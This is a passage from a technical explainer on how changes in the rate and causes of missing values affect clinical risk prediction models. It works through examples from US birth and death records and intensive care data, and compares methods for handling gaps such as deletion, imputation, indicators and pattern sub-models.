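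The old model's error is $b^2 + 1 = 10$. Always predicting the average would give an error of 2, the variance of $Y$, so the old model's error is five times as large. Whenever $a = -b/c$, as here, the ratio of the two errors is $(b^2+1)/(c^2+1)$, which has no upper limit because $b$ can be arbitrarily large.

These examples show that very large errors are possible, but not how common they are. Zhou and colleagues also took inputs from three public datasets, on census income, bank marketing and thyroid tests, and simulated the outcomes and the missing values. When they drew the missingness rates at random, a linear model fitted to the old pattern had errors of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.32 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.36, 0.43 and 0.25 for a linear model fitted to the new pattern. The old model was worse on all three datasets, but still much better than guessing the average.

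The type of model matters too. In a simulated version of the redundant example, the linear model fitted to the old pattern had an error of 1.26 times the variance, compared with 0.18 for one fitted to the new pattern. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had an error of 0.17 in both cases, presumably because trees can learn to use whichever field is filled in. In the confounded example, XGBoost's error was 0.48 when fitted to the old pattern and 0.20 when fitted to the new one, because there is no second copy of the missing information for it to use. The same paper derives a correction formula for linear models.

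### What a flag fixes

In a variation on the smoking example, the form marks missing answers as "unknown", and a random half of all patients in the training year have an unknown smoking status. The model can then predict a risk of 10% for recorded smokers, 2% for recorded non-smokers and 3.6%, the population average, for patients whose status is unknown.

If the share of unknowns later falls to 10% or rises to 90%, all three risks stay the same because the unknowns are still a random sample of all patients, so the model remains well calibrated. It becomes less useful when more answers are missing, since more patients get the same uninformative 3.6%. Its AUROC is 0.68 with complete recording and 0.64 when half of the answers are missing.

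Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this. They treat the mask $\xi$, which marks what is missing, as an extra set of inputs. With the mask included, they show that missingness shift is a case of covariate shift if values go missing at a constant random rate, or at a rate that depends only on inputs that are always recorded. Covariate shift means that the mix of records changes while the risk for any given record stays the same.

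The proof is short, and it shows where the condition comes in. Split the inputs into $x_c$, which are always recorded, and $x_m$, which can go missing. The probability of a given record together with outcome $Y$ is

$$P(Y, \tilde x_m, \xi, x_c) = \sum_{x_m} P(\xi \mid Y, x_m, x_c)\; P(Y, x_m, x_c)$$

where the sum runs over all the true values $x_m$ that could lie behind the record. The $P(\xi \mid \dots)$ term describes how the clerks and forms of that year leave gaps. If gaps depend only on $x_c$, this term is the same for every item in the sum and for every outcome, so it moves outside the sum. The risk for this record is this expression divided by its total over all outcomes, and the term cancels. All that remains is $P(Y, X)$, which missingness shift leaves alone by definition.

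If the gaps depend on the outcome or on the missing values themselves, the term doesn't cancel, and the risk still depends on that year's recording habits. The condition for cancelling is stricter than "missing at random", which allows the gaps to depend on the outcome.

Even when the condition holds, a flag helps only if the training records contain enough examples of the missing value. In the confounded example, $X_1$ was never missing in the training year, so its flag would be the same in every record and the model could not learn how to predict when $X_1$ is missing. A model fitted to 2013 births has the same problem if it uses "treatment to stop early labour", which the 2014 public file omits.

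A second difficulty is that covariate shift leaves the best possible prediction for each record unchanged, but real models only approximate that prediction. A logistic regression that fits common records well and rare ones badly will become less accurate overall if the rare ones become common, even though the true risk for each record has not changed.

### The same flag for different reasons

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 training records lack an item, perhaps because the patients arrived too ill for anyone to ask about it. These patients have an average risk of 8%, and the other 9,500 have an average risk of 3.6%. A model that flags when the item is missing learns to predict 8% for these patients, which is correct.

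In the later year, a software fault wipes the item from 1,000 of those 9,500 records at random. There are now 1,500 records without it:

| Why the item is missing | Patients | Risk | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient too ill | 500 | 8.0% | 40 |
| Software fault | 1,000 | 3.6% | 36 |
| Both together | 1,500 | 5.07% | 76 |

The model still predicts an 8% risk of death for each of them, or 120 deaths instead of 76. The flag correctly marks the value as missing in both years, but it doesn't distinguish patients who were too ill to answer from those whose values are missing because of a software fault.

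The predictions in this example go wrong because the old gaps were related to the outcome, even though the new gaps are completely random. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* that, in general, the best prediction for each record stays the same only if the gaps in both the training year and the later year depend solely on recorded values.

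A change in missingness can make predictions wrong, but the damage is sometimes small. In some of the simulations, a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself, which violates the condition. The best predictor for the old missingness pattern still lost only a little accuracy under the new one, and almost none when the inputs were highly correlated. A plausible reason is that the missing value can largely be inferred from correlated inputs.

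The reverse change also causes errors. If the software fault is present in the training year, the model learns a risk of 5.07% for patients with missing values. Once somebody fixes the fault, only the very ill patients are missing the item, and the model predicts 5.07% for them when their real risk is 8%.

Something like this may have happened to smoking data in the US birth file. In 2013, about 13% of the births with no usable smoking answer came from states that asked the question in a comparable form, where the answer had been left blank. By 2014, the file included answers from more states, and that share had risen to about 28%. If a blank answer is linked to higher risk than living in a state without a comparable question, the average risk among births marked "smoking unknown" rose between the two years. An analyst can avoid this error by using the reporting flags to give each kind of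 missing answer its own category.

One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the fact that a value is missing. Catoire and colleagues distinguish the risk given only the recorded values, $P(Y \mid X_o)$, from the risk given both those values and which values are missing, $P(Y \mid X_o, M)$. A model could estimate either. In the software fault example, a patient without the item has a risk of 3.82% by the first definition, which is the average for all 10,000 patients. By the second, the risk is 8% in the training year and 5.07% later.

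A model that always predicts 3.82% for these patients is unaffected by the software fault, but it was badly wrong about the ill patients even before the fault. Using the gaps makes predictions more accurate as long as recording stays the same, but a change in recording can make them wrong. Catoire and colleagues conclude that before designing a model, developers have to weigh the gain in accuracy against the risk that recording will change.

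The first probability is also harder to estimate. A developer can estimate the risk among patients with a given pattern of missing values directly from the training records. Estimating the risk regardless of the pattern requires knowing how outcomes among patients with a missing value depend on what that value would have been. The records don't contain this information, so the developer has to make an assumption about why the values are missing.

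### How much a gap reveals in birth and death records

The 8% in that example was invented, and real gaps can reveal far more. Published reports often give the share of missing values among deaths and among all births, and Bayes' rule turns these shares into a risk:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{missing}) = \frac{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{death}) \times P(\text{death})}{P(\text{missing})}$$

In the 2003 linked file, birth weight was originally missing for 3.85% of infant-death records and 0.09% of births, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. The file has 28,012 infant deaths. For the number of births, Almli, Ely and colleagues (2020), in *Infant Mortality Attributable to Birth Defects*, counted 3,998,383 in 2003 after dropping records without a usable length of pregnancy. Adding back the 1.4% that they dropped on average gives a death rate of roughly 6.9 per 1,000. The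 risk of death when birth weight was missing was therefore about

$$\frac{0.0385 \times 0.0069}{0.0009} \approx 30\%$$

That is 43 times the average. Because the Center rounds 0.09%, the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 31%.

The same calculation works for other items and years. Each "average risk" below is the overall rate of the outcome in the same data:

| Missing item | Missing when the baby died | Missing overall | Average risk | Implied risk when missing |
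|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth weight, 2003 | 3.85% | 0.09% | 0.69% | about 30% |
| Birth weight, 2024 | 5.1% | 0.09% | 0.55% | about 31% |
| Length of pregnancy, 2003–2017 | 7.8% | 1.4% | 0.64% | about 3.6% |
| Any of several items, stillbirths, 2015–2019 | 18% | 2.5% | 0.56% | about 4% |

In the two rows for birth weight, two changes nearly cancel. Between 2003 and 2024, the share of deaths with no recorded weight rose by a third, but infant deaths became rarer. A model that had learned in 2003 to treat a missing weight as a 30% risk would therefore still have been about right in 2024, at least on average.

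A clerical fault would harm the model's accuracy much more. *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Kernel-Based Estimators in Large-Scale Causal Inference* (2026) reports that weight was missing for only 2,751 of 3,491,735 single births in 2023. Because this group is so small, adding even a small fraction of ordinary babies would greatly lower its average risk. Starting from the 2003 figures, if a software fault deleted the weight of one baby in every thousand, the risk of death among babies with no recorded weight would fall from 30% to about 14%. If it deleted one in a hundred, the risk would fall to about 3%, but the model would still predict 30%, and its total predicted deaths would rise by roughly 40%.

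Filling in missing weights also changes what the "not stated" flag means. After the Center copied in weights from similar records, only 0.61% of infant deaths and 0.02% of births in the 2003 file still lacked a weight. These figures imply a risk of death of roughly 20% for the babies whose weights were still missing. A model fitted to the original records would therefore overpredict risk for the "not stated" babies in the published file. It would also treat the filled-in weights as real measurements unless it used the Center's flag for them.

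Missing length of pregnancy is a weaker sign, at about six times the average risk. Almli and colleagues calculated it from the mother's last period and counted it as unusable if it was missing, under 20 weeks, over 44 weeks or incompatible with the birth weight. That category mixes medical emergencies with forgotten dates and typing errors, much like the table with the software fault. They report excluding 7.8% of deaths, but their totals before and after exclusions, 384,223 and 349,049, imply 9.2%. The higher figure implies a risk of about 4.2%.

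In *Reevaluating the link between maternal age and stillbirth risk*, Sarnak, Stolte and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of stillbirth records lacked at least one item they needed, most often the mother's education, which was missing from 14%. They had to exclude 476,106 records in all, 2.5% of their sample. By a rough calculation, about 4% of the excluded records were stillbirths, compared with 0.47% of the records they kept.

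Part of the reason must be that a stillbirth goes on a fetal death certificate and a live birth on a birth certificate, so a missing answer about education partly reveals which form was used. A model that used this gap as an input would look accurate on past records, but a doctor could not use it during a pregnancy, because neither form is filled in until the outcome is known. The apparent accuracy would also disappear if the states improved their fetal death certificates.

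Similarly, a birth weight may be missing because the baby died before anyone could weigh it. Whether the missing value helps with prediction then depends on when the hospital runs the model.

### When doctors change what they measure

In hospital and clinic records, a value is often missing because a doctor saw no reason to measure it. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of cholesterol. A family doctor rarely tests patients who look healthy, so a patient with no cholesterol result may have a lower risk of heart disease than one with a normal result. A model can use this pattern to predict risk. But if the doctor then learns that cholesterol is one of the model's inputs, she may start testing everyone, and a missing result would no longer indicate lower risk.

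Groenwold simulated this with 20,000 patients, 34% of whom had the outcome. Doctors measured one predictor in about half of the patients, mainly those at higher risk, so patients without a measurement had a risk of only about 20%. The model was a logistic regression with a missingness indicator. He then applied it to 20,000 new patients with the same underlying risks, under four patterns of measurement:

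| Who gets measured in the new data | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Average error of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same habits as before | 0.699 | 0.02 | −0.4 points |
| Everyone | 0.663 | −0.47 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | 0.12 | −2.4 points |
| Nobody | 0.500 | 0.78 | −15.1 points |

When doctors measure everyone, no values are missing, but the predictions are about 10 percentage points too high on average. The model learned the risk for measured patients from people doctors were worried about, and it now applies that risk to everyone. A change in missingness can therefore make predictions wrong even for patients with complete records.

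When doctors measure a random half of patients, the average error is small, but the AUROC is barely better than chance. The model predicts a low risk for everyone without a measurement, even though these patients are now no healthier than the rest. An analyst who checked only average calibration would miss most of the decline in performance.

When doctors kept their old measurement habits, the model also beat one that had complete data in both sets of patients, which reached an AUROC of 0.663. Doctors chose whom to measure partly based on a second risk factor that was never in the records, so which values were missing gave the model information that no recorded value did. Rockenschaub and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where missingness depended on the outcome. Two of their methods did better than the true formula applied to complete data until the missingness changed, and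 then often did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

These simulations use strong effects, and real testing habits probably change less abruptly, but those habits do vary, even within a week. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* counts how many different laboratory tests 31,692 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess each had in their first 24 hours. Among patients who later did well, those admitted at weekends had fewer tests than similar patients admitted on weekdays. A missing test on a Saturday may therefore be due to short staffing in the laboratory as much as to the patient's good health.

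The authors also allow for a measurement to affect the outcome, for example when a test reveals an infection and a doctor treats it. If the hospital starts testing more patients, some who would have died will live. The true risks have then changed along with the records, so this is no longer missingness shift alone, and even a model that handled missing values perfectly would still be wrong.

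## Ways of handling missing values and how each behaves when rates change

Developers have to decide how a model will treat missing values before they know how complete later records will be. They can delete incomplete records, fill the gaps with estimates, or let the model use the fact that a value is missing as information. None of these methods helps when a missing answer looks the same as a real "no", because a program can only treat a value as missing if the record marks it that way.

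### Deleting incomplete records

The simplest method is to delete every training record with a missing value and fit the model to the rest. Anand (2025), in *Predicting VBAC Outcomes from U.S. Natality Data*, did this with US births from 2017 to 2023. The models predict whether a woman who has had a caesarean and now attempts labour will give birth vaginally. Of 738,242 such births, Anand deleted the 95,213 that were missing at least one of 47 items, leaving 643,029, and reasoned that such a large dataset could spare them. The best model, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.729.

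That figure comes from a random fifth of the complete records, so it applies only to women with complete records. If recording stays the same, about one woman in eight will have a missing value, and the training data included no such women. The clinic then has to refuse her a prediction, find the value or guess it.

The women whose records Anand deleted may not be a random sample of mothers. Anand's inputs included marital status, which the public birth files have lacked for California since 2017. California has about an eighth of US births, close to the share of records that Anand deleted, so the deletions may have removed nearly all of the state's records. A model that requires marital status could then calculate risk for almost nobody there.

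Deletion also excludes more patients as a model uses more inputs. If each of 47 items is missing for 1% of patients, independently of the others, only $0.99^{47}$ = 62% of records are complete. If the rate rises to 2%, the share falls to 39%. A small rise in missingness can therefore leave many patients without a score, even if predictions for the others stay accurate.

A model developed by deleting patients with incomplete records estimates the risk among patients with complete records. When missingness falls, it can score more patients, including some like those the developer deleted. As Catoire and colleagues explain, its estimates are right for later patients with complete records, whatever causes the gaps, as long as the causes stay the same. If the causes change, the estimates stay right only if having a complete record doesn't help predict the outcome once the recorded values are known.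 In Groenwold's simulation, a complete record did help predict the outcome, by a lot, so a model fitted only to the measured patients would overpredict once doctors measured everyone.

### Filling gaps with a stored value

A developer can instead replace each missing value with that item's median from the training year, or with the most common answer for yes-or-no items. Every patient then gets a prediction, and the hospital needs only a short list of these values.

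Filling a gap this way has a drawback, because it discards the flag that marks the answer as missing. If a random half of all smoking answers are missing and the developer fills them with "no", the smokers among them end up in the "no" group, just as they would with a form that never flagged missing answers. If recording later becomes complete, the model overpredicts risk for everyone in that group.

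The stored value can also be very misleading for some patients. Babies with no recorded birth weight had about a 31% risk of death in 2024, but filling in the median would treat them as if they were of ordinary size.

The missing rate affects the weights on other inputs too. Take two blood tests, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each scaled to have an average and median of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is $\rho$, and the outcome is their sum, $Y = X_1 + X_2$. If $X_1$ is missing for a random share $m$ of patients and the developer fills the gaps with 0, the best weights for a linear model are

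$$w_1 = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-(1-m)\rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = 1 + \frac{m\rho}{1-(1-m)\rho^2}$$

With complete data, the weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1. With a correlation of 0.75 and half of the $X_1$ values missing, the weight on $X_1$ falls to 0.61 and the weight on $X_2$ rises to 1.52, because $X_2$ is also used to make up for the missing $X_1$ values. The model applies the same weights to patients with both results, so it gives $X_2$ too much weight for them.

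### Estimating the missing value from the others

*Regression imputation* predicts the missing value from the patient's other items. In the blood test example, it replaces a missing $X_1$ with $0.75X_2$. The weights of 1 and 1 are then right at any missing rate, because $0.75X_2$ is the average $X_1$ among patients with that $X_2$. Here is the average squared error for each method, in an example where the variance of $Y$ is 3.5:

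| Method | $X_1$ missing in training | Error if $X_1$ is always recorded later | Error if half are missing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median fill | Never | 0 | 0.50 |
| Median fill | Half the time | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Regression imputation | Never or half the time | 0 | 0.22 |

Regression imputation still works here whether the rate of missing values rises or falls, because the values go missing randomly. If doctors instead skip measuring $X_1$ in patients who look well, the imputed values will be too high for those patients, and the size of the overall error will depend on how many tests doctors skip.

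Filling in a single estimate also leaves out the uncertainty about the missing value, which can distort the predicted risk. Suppose a patient's log-odds are equally likely to be −1 or −5, depending on a missing test result. The two risks are 26.9% and 0.7%, which average 13.8%. If the program fills in the middle value, it gets log-odds of −3 and a risk of only 4.7%.

*Multiple imputation* draws several plausible values for each missing value, which produces several completed datasets. The developer fits a model to each one and averages either the coefficients or the predictions.

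Imputation is harder to use at the bedside. During development, it should take the outcome into account, or it will weaken the apparent link between the missing item and the outcome, but a new patient's outcome is not yet known. Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, handles this by adding the new patient to the training data with the outcome marked as missing, then imputing everything together. A hospital can do this only if it has the training data and enough computing power.

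### Indicators and separate models for each pattern

A missingness indicator is an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it isn't. The developer fills the gap with a fixed number, and the model learns how much to raise or lower the predicted risk for patients whose value is missing.

With *pattern sub-models*, the developer fits a separate model for each combination of missing items, using only the patients with that combination. Mertens shows that this is the same as an indicator model with extra interaction terms, which let the weights on the other items change when one item is missing. With one complete input and two that can be missing, an ordinary logistic regression has 4 coefficients, the indicator model has 6 and the pattern sub-models have 12 in total.

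The extra terms matter in the blood test example. An indicator shifts the prediction by the same amount for every patient missing $X_1$, but these patients need a different weight on $X_2$, so the errors are the same as with the median fill. Pattern sub-models do as well as regression imputation, with errors of 0 and 0.22, if the training data include patients with and without $X_1$.

Later patients may have combinations of missing items that were rare or absent in training. Twelve items that can each be missing give 4,096 possible combinations. In one of Mertens's simulated settings, with 1,000 patients and about half of the records incomplete, fewer than one patient on average lacked both of the items that could be missing. If a later form dropped both items, the developer would have no usable model for any patient.

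When missingness falls, more patients have complete records. Their predictions then come from a formula fitted to the patients who had complete records when the model was developed, so they can be inaccurate for the same reason as predictions from a model developed after deleting incomplete records.

Researchers disagree about how well these methods work even when recording stays the same. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, predicted bloodstream infections in 30,862 episodes of catheter use at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Indicators had the highest average AUROC, up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 for a median fill and 0.768 for regression imputation. But Mertens concludes from simulations that indicators and pattern sub-models are unlikely to be broadly suitable, and prefers to average predictions over many imputations.

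Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good prediction. Mertens compares each prediction with the patient's true risk given all inputs, including the hidden ones. Gao and colleagues compare it with whether the patient actually got an infection. If a value's absence helps predict the outcome, using that information improves predictions by Gao and colleagues' standard but can worsen them by Mertens's. Neither study tests a change in recording. Gao and colleagues split records from 2012 and 2013 at random and warn that later changes in missing data could affect models with indicators.

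### Tree models that accept missing values

A decision tree sorts patients through a series of splits, such as whether a baby weighed less than 1,500 grams. At each split, XGBoost learns which branch to use for patients with a missing value. The developer doesn't have to fill in missing values, and the trees can use missingness as information.

XGBoost can learn how to handle missing values only from training records with gaps. *MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) tested it on ten public datasets after deleting some values, with the chance of a gap depending on other recorded items. When trained on complete data, it had an average AUROC of 0.912 on complete test data, 0.823 when 15% of test values were missing and 0.753 when 30% were missing. When trained with 30% missing, it scored 0.862 at the same rate and about 0.90 on complete data. In these tests, a rise in the missing rate from zero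 was therefore much more harmful than a fall.

### Which probability the model estimates

These methods do not all estimate the same risk. Catoire and colleagues call $P(Y \mid X_o)$, the risk given only the recorded values, the *missingness-unconditional* probability. The *missingness-conditional* probability, $P(Y \mid X_o, M)$, also conditions on which values are missing. Multiple imputation without indicators is meant to estimate the first, while indicators, pattern sub-models and trees that accept missing values are meant to estimate the second.

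The missingness-conditional probability uses more information than the missingness-unconditional probability, but it can change when recording changes, whereas the unconditional probability stays the same. A developer can estimate the conditional probability whatever the reason values are missing, given enough records of each missingness pattern and a suitable model.

Estimating the missingness-unconditional probability requires the stronger assumption that, among patients with the same recorded values and the same outcome, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. The imputation model and the risk model must also be correct. If smokers leave the smoking question blank more often than otherwise similar non-smokers, the assumption fails, and ordinary multiple imputation can get the risk wrong.

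The missingness-conditional and missingness-unconditional probabilities are equal when knowing which values are missing adds no information about the outcome beyond the recorded values. Catoire and colleagues tested the theory in five simulated settings, with missing rates from 0 to 70%. Pattern sub-models came close to the best missingness-conditional prediction in all five. Multiple imputation came close to the best missingness-unconditional prediction in three settings, but to neither prediction in the other two, where a value itself affected whether it was missing.

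A model can still depend on recording habits after missing values are filled in. If a program assigns exactly the median weight to thousands of babies whose weight is missing, a decision tree can separate them from the rest and learn their risk. Catoire and colleagues explain that filling gaps with a fixed value and then fitting a sufficiently flexible model estimates the missingness-conditional probability, even without a missingness indicator.

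They also compared methods on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, of whom 147 had severe injuries. The inputs were age, altered mental status, a clotting disorder and low blood oxygen. The oxygen item was missing for 33% of severely injured patients and 14% of the others, so the gap was informative. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Method | All patients | Patients with complete records |
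|---|---|---|
| Pattern sub-models | 0.165 | 0.129 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| Multiple imputation with indicators | 0.299 | 0.298 |

The paper interprets the result for pattern sub-models as a sign that missingness carries useful information. But giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would score 0.170, so pattern sub-models barely beat this baseline, and the other two methods did much worse. Multiple imputation did badly even for patients with no missing values, which suggests a problem with the fitted models and not only with the missing data. The paper suggests that the indicator model did badly because it lacked interaction terms. Pattern sub-models also did worse than multiple imputation for some rare patterns, such as the one in which 15 patients lacked both the oxygen and the clotting items.

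The comparison didn't include a change in recording, such as a hospital starting to measure blood oxygen routinely.

### Using the same method from development to the clinic

Developers, testers and users of a model often handle missing values differently. For example, QRISK, a British model of heart disease and stroke risk, was developed using multiple imputation, but in practice the program fills gaps with averages or the most common category.

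In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios to see which combinations of methods work. Each scenario had 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for testing. One of two inputs was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The reason values were missing could differ between the development and test groups, but the missing rate was always the same in both.

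If the clinic will require complete records, one recommendation is to develop and test the model on complete data, or on data completed by multiple imputation that uses the outcome. This worked in most scenarios but failed when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. Regression imputation and mean imputation also gave biased test results in those cases.

If the clinic will accept gaps, they recommend handling them with the same method at every stage. When the clinic filled gaps with the mean, models developed with any other method had worse calibration. This may be because, as in the blood test example, the weight on $X_2$ fitted to complete data is too low once a fixed number replaces $X_1$. Because multiple imputation is hard to do in a clinic, they suggest regression imputation or pattern sub-models instead.

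How researchers handled missing values in the test data affected the accuracy of the test results more than how the developer had handled missing values. Anyone testing an existing model should therefore handle them as the clinic will, even if the developer handled them differently.

Tsvetanova and colleagues also studied 6,600 patients who had lung surgery, 204 of whom died within 90 days. When they assumed the clinic would use regression or multiple imputation, testing with either gave similar results, but testing with a mean fill, deletion or pattern sub-models gave quite different ones. The registry had already removed items with more than 20% missing, so the differences could be larger in data with more missing values.

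Using the same method throughout doesn't by itself prevent errors when the missing rate changes. In the blood test example, if the developer and the clinic both used a median fill, the model would still have an error of 0.12 when $X_1$ became complete. Regression imputation would have no error, because its weights don't depend on the missing rate.

### Training for gaps that have not happened yet

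Developers can also prepare a model for a rise in missing values. In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) start with an ordinary fill, such as the mean, and train a program to adjust it. They train this program together with the prediction model to produce values that lead to good predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from the original fill.

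They tested this on 36 datasets, five of them medical, with different missing rates in training and testing. The table compares its accuracy, the share of cases it classified correctly, with that of the best of five ordinary methods. They picked the best of the five after seeing the test results, which gave the ordinary methods an advantage.

| Missing in training | Missing in testing | Average difference in accuracy | Share of comparisons won |
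|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points | 82% |

The method helped a lot when missingness rose to 50% or more, but did slightly worse when missingness fell or rose only to 30%. When training and test data had the same gaps, it was on average 0.4 points less accurate than the fill it started from. The exact pattern is uncertain because the rows' percentages imply different numbers of comparisons, so some of the jump between 30% and 50% could come from a different mix of datasets or reasons for the gaps.

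Salvador and colleagues also found only a weak link between how accurately a method filled in the missing values and how well the final model predicted, with rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.32. A developer therefore can't choose a method just by checking how close its filled-in values are to the true ones.

MIRRAMS, the method that Lee, Kang and Kim propose, is a neural network that trains on extra gaps. In each round of training, a program copies the records and hides a further 20% of the values at random. The network then minimises

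$$L = L_1 + 15\,L_2 + 15\,L_3$$

$L_1$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions on the original records, and $L_2$ is the same penalty on the copies with extra missing values. $L_3$ penalises predictions for a copy that disagree with the outcome the network predicted from the original. It applies only to records where the network's predicted outcome for the original had a probability of at least 95%.

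These are the average AUROCs on the ten datasets, again with gaps that depend on other recorded items:

| Missing in training | Missing in testing | XGBoost | MIRRAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.912 | 0.919 |
| 0% | 30% | 0.753 | 0.876 |
| 15% | 30% | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| 15% | 0% | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.862 | 0.871 |

The largest gain came when the training data were complete and the test data were not. When both were complete, the extra masking did not reduce performance on average. Lee and colleagues say that MIRRAMS consistently outperformed the other methods, but XGBoost was very slightly ahead when missingness fell from 15% to zero.

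They did not train XGBoost on copies of the data with extra missing values, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from masking alone and how much requires the new network. They report only AUROC for these comparisons, so the effect on calibration is unknown. Hiding values at random is also quite different from losing one item across a whole state when a new form removes it.

### Modelling when doctors order tests

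In hospital data, the timing of tests can also carry information. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* uses a neural network called DeepJoint to predict, from a patient's laboratory results so far, how long the patient will survive, when the next tests will happen and which tests they will be. The network has to make all three predictions from one internal summary of the patient, which the authors hope makes it less dependent on the testing habits in its training data.

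They tested it on the 31,692 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours. They trained one version on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, with equal numbers in each group, and tested both on the same weekend patients. The measure was the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times. The *transfer loss* is the absolute difference between the two versions' scores, so a smaller number means that the change of setting mattered less. The standard deviations are in brackets:

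| Model | Transfer loss at 30 days | Overall transfer loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.013 (0.010) | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Same inputs, predicts survival only | 0.021 (0.012) | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Ignores timing and missingness | 0.020 (0.014) | 0.016 (0.012) |
| Last results plus a count of each test | 0.022 (0.012) | 0.017 (0.010) |

The models that ignored testing patterns did not transfer better than the others, although developers often leave these patterns out to improve transfer. This doesn't contradict the theory that the missingness-unconditional probability is unaffected by missingness shift, because these models filled gaps with the last result or an average, which isn't a reliable way to estimate that probability.

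The evidence for DeepJoint is weak. Its overall transfer loss was the same as that of a model with the same inputs that predicted only survival, and most of the differences are about the size of the standard deviations. In the random split, which mixed weekday and weekend patients, DeepJoint did about as well as the survival-only model, so the extra tasks did little harm to its performance. The model with test counts was among the best in the random split but had one of the largest overall transfer losses. The authors see this as a trade-off between accuracy in a familiar setting and accuracy after a change.

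The change from weekdays to weekends is also fairly mild. The study kept only patients who had each of the 21 tests at least once in the first day, so it concerns when and how often doctors repeat a test. It can't show what would happen if a test disappeared from the records altogether.

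## What tests on later years have found

A test on later records shows the combined effect of changes in patients, treatments and forms. Even if the model's accuracy is stable, the test can't show whether the changes were all small or their effects cancelled out.

### Infant deaths in 2013 and 2014

The September 2026 infant-death study covers a year in which US birth records became noticeably more complete. Foo and Chang fitted their model to 300,000 births from 2013, and it still worked well on 100,000 births from 2014, with an AUROC of 0.854 and a calibration slope of 0.965.

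They prepared both years' records with the same program, which used the official reporting flags and each year's own codes for race. The records group the number of prenatal visits into eleven ordered categories and use code 12 when the number is missing. The program treated code 12 as missing; otherwise, the model would have ranked these mothers above those with the most visits.

Foo and Chang then filled in missing values for both 2013 and 2014 with medians from the 2013 sample. This makes the test realistic, because nobody using the model in early 2014 could have known that year's medians.

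But filling missing values with the median removes the flags that the program had read, so a missing smoking answer becomes "non-smoker". The same problem affects race, for which the model has separate yes-or-no inputs for Black, Hispanic and other mothers. When a mother's race was unknown, the program marked all three as missing to avoid assigning her to the reference group. None of these groups accounts for half of US births, so the median of each input is "no", and the fill puts her in the reference group anyway.

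The death rate among all US resident births hardly changed between the two years, from 0.589% to 0.583%, which makes them a fairly good setting for studying the effect of a change in records. But the change in records probably had little effect on this model, because only three of its twelve inputs (smoking, education and the month of the first prenatal visit) became much more complete when states adopted the new form. Birth weight was nearly complete in both years.

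A rough calculation for smoking shows how small the effect could be. Suppose that 8% of mothers smoke and that their babies have a 1% risk of death, compared with 0.5% for other babies. If the share of smokers recorded as smokers rises from 86% to 94%, the risk among recorded non-smokers falls from 0.506% to 0.503%, a change too small for any test on 100,000 births to detect.

Larger errors could also go unnoticed if they affected only some babies. The six states that switched forms had about 6% of US births, so the 2014 test sample would include roughly 6,000 babies from those states and 34 deaths among them. Chance could move the number of deaths by a third in either direction. If the model overpredicted deaths in those states by 30%, its total for the whole sample would be only about 2% too high, well within the margin of error of about 8% for 561 deaths.

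Neither the paper nor its five appendices break down the results by missing data or certificate version. The stable average therefore doesn't show whether the model was well calibrated for babies with filled-in values or for those whose states had just changed forms. It also doesn't show how well the model would perform over a longer gap between years or after losing an important input.

### Good averages and undecided babies

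Foo and Chang mainly asked how many births a developer needs before a model's decisions become reliable. For 4,000 babies from 2014, they calculated a range of uncertainty around each baby's predicted risk as the training data grew. They counted a decision as settled if the whole range was above or below the 5% threshold for extra follow-up.

One rule for when to stop collecting data was based on the whole population. It required settled decisions for at least 90% of babies and a range no wider than one percentage point for at least 90%. In 1,000 runs that shuffled the order of births within each month, collection always stopped at 141,345 births, after about 808 deaths. At that point, decisions were still unsettled for only 1.3% of all babies.

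Most babies, though, are far enough below the threshold that their decisions are easy. Only about 2.4% had a range that reached 5% or more, so the model might refer them for follow-up. Of these babies, 56.8% were undecided, and 41% still were even using all 300,000 births.

These percentages are somewhat high because Foo and Chang made the ranges wide enough to hold for all 4,000 babies at all 18 planned checks at once. Ordinary 95% ranges would settle more decisions.

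The ranges also leave out some uncertainty, because they allow for the limited number of births but assume that the model has the right form. In one of the paper's simulations, the model left out a curved effect of one input, and in every run that stopped, at least one decision counted as settled was wrong. A change in missingness can also make the model wrong without widening the ranges. Small errors matter most for babies close to the threshold, and the AUROC and calibration slope for the whole sample are poor measures of the model's accuracy for those babies.

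### New software in intensive care

The 2008 software change at Beth Israel Deaconess caused a much larger loss of accuracy. The public version of the hospital's intensive care data hides the real dates, so most researchers had tested their models on random splits. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the year of each admission for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*.

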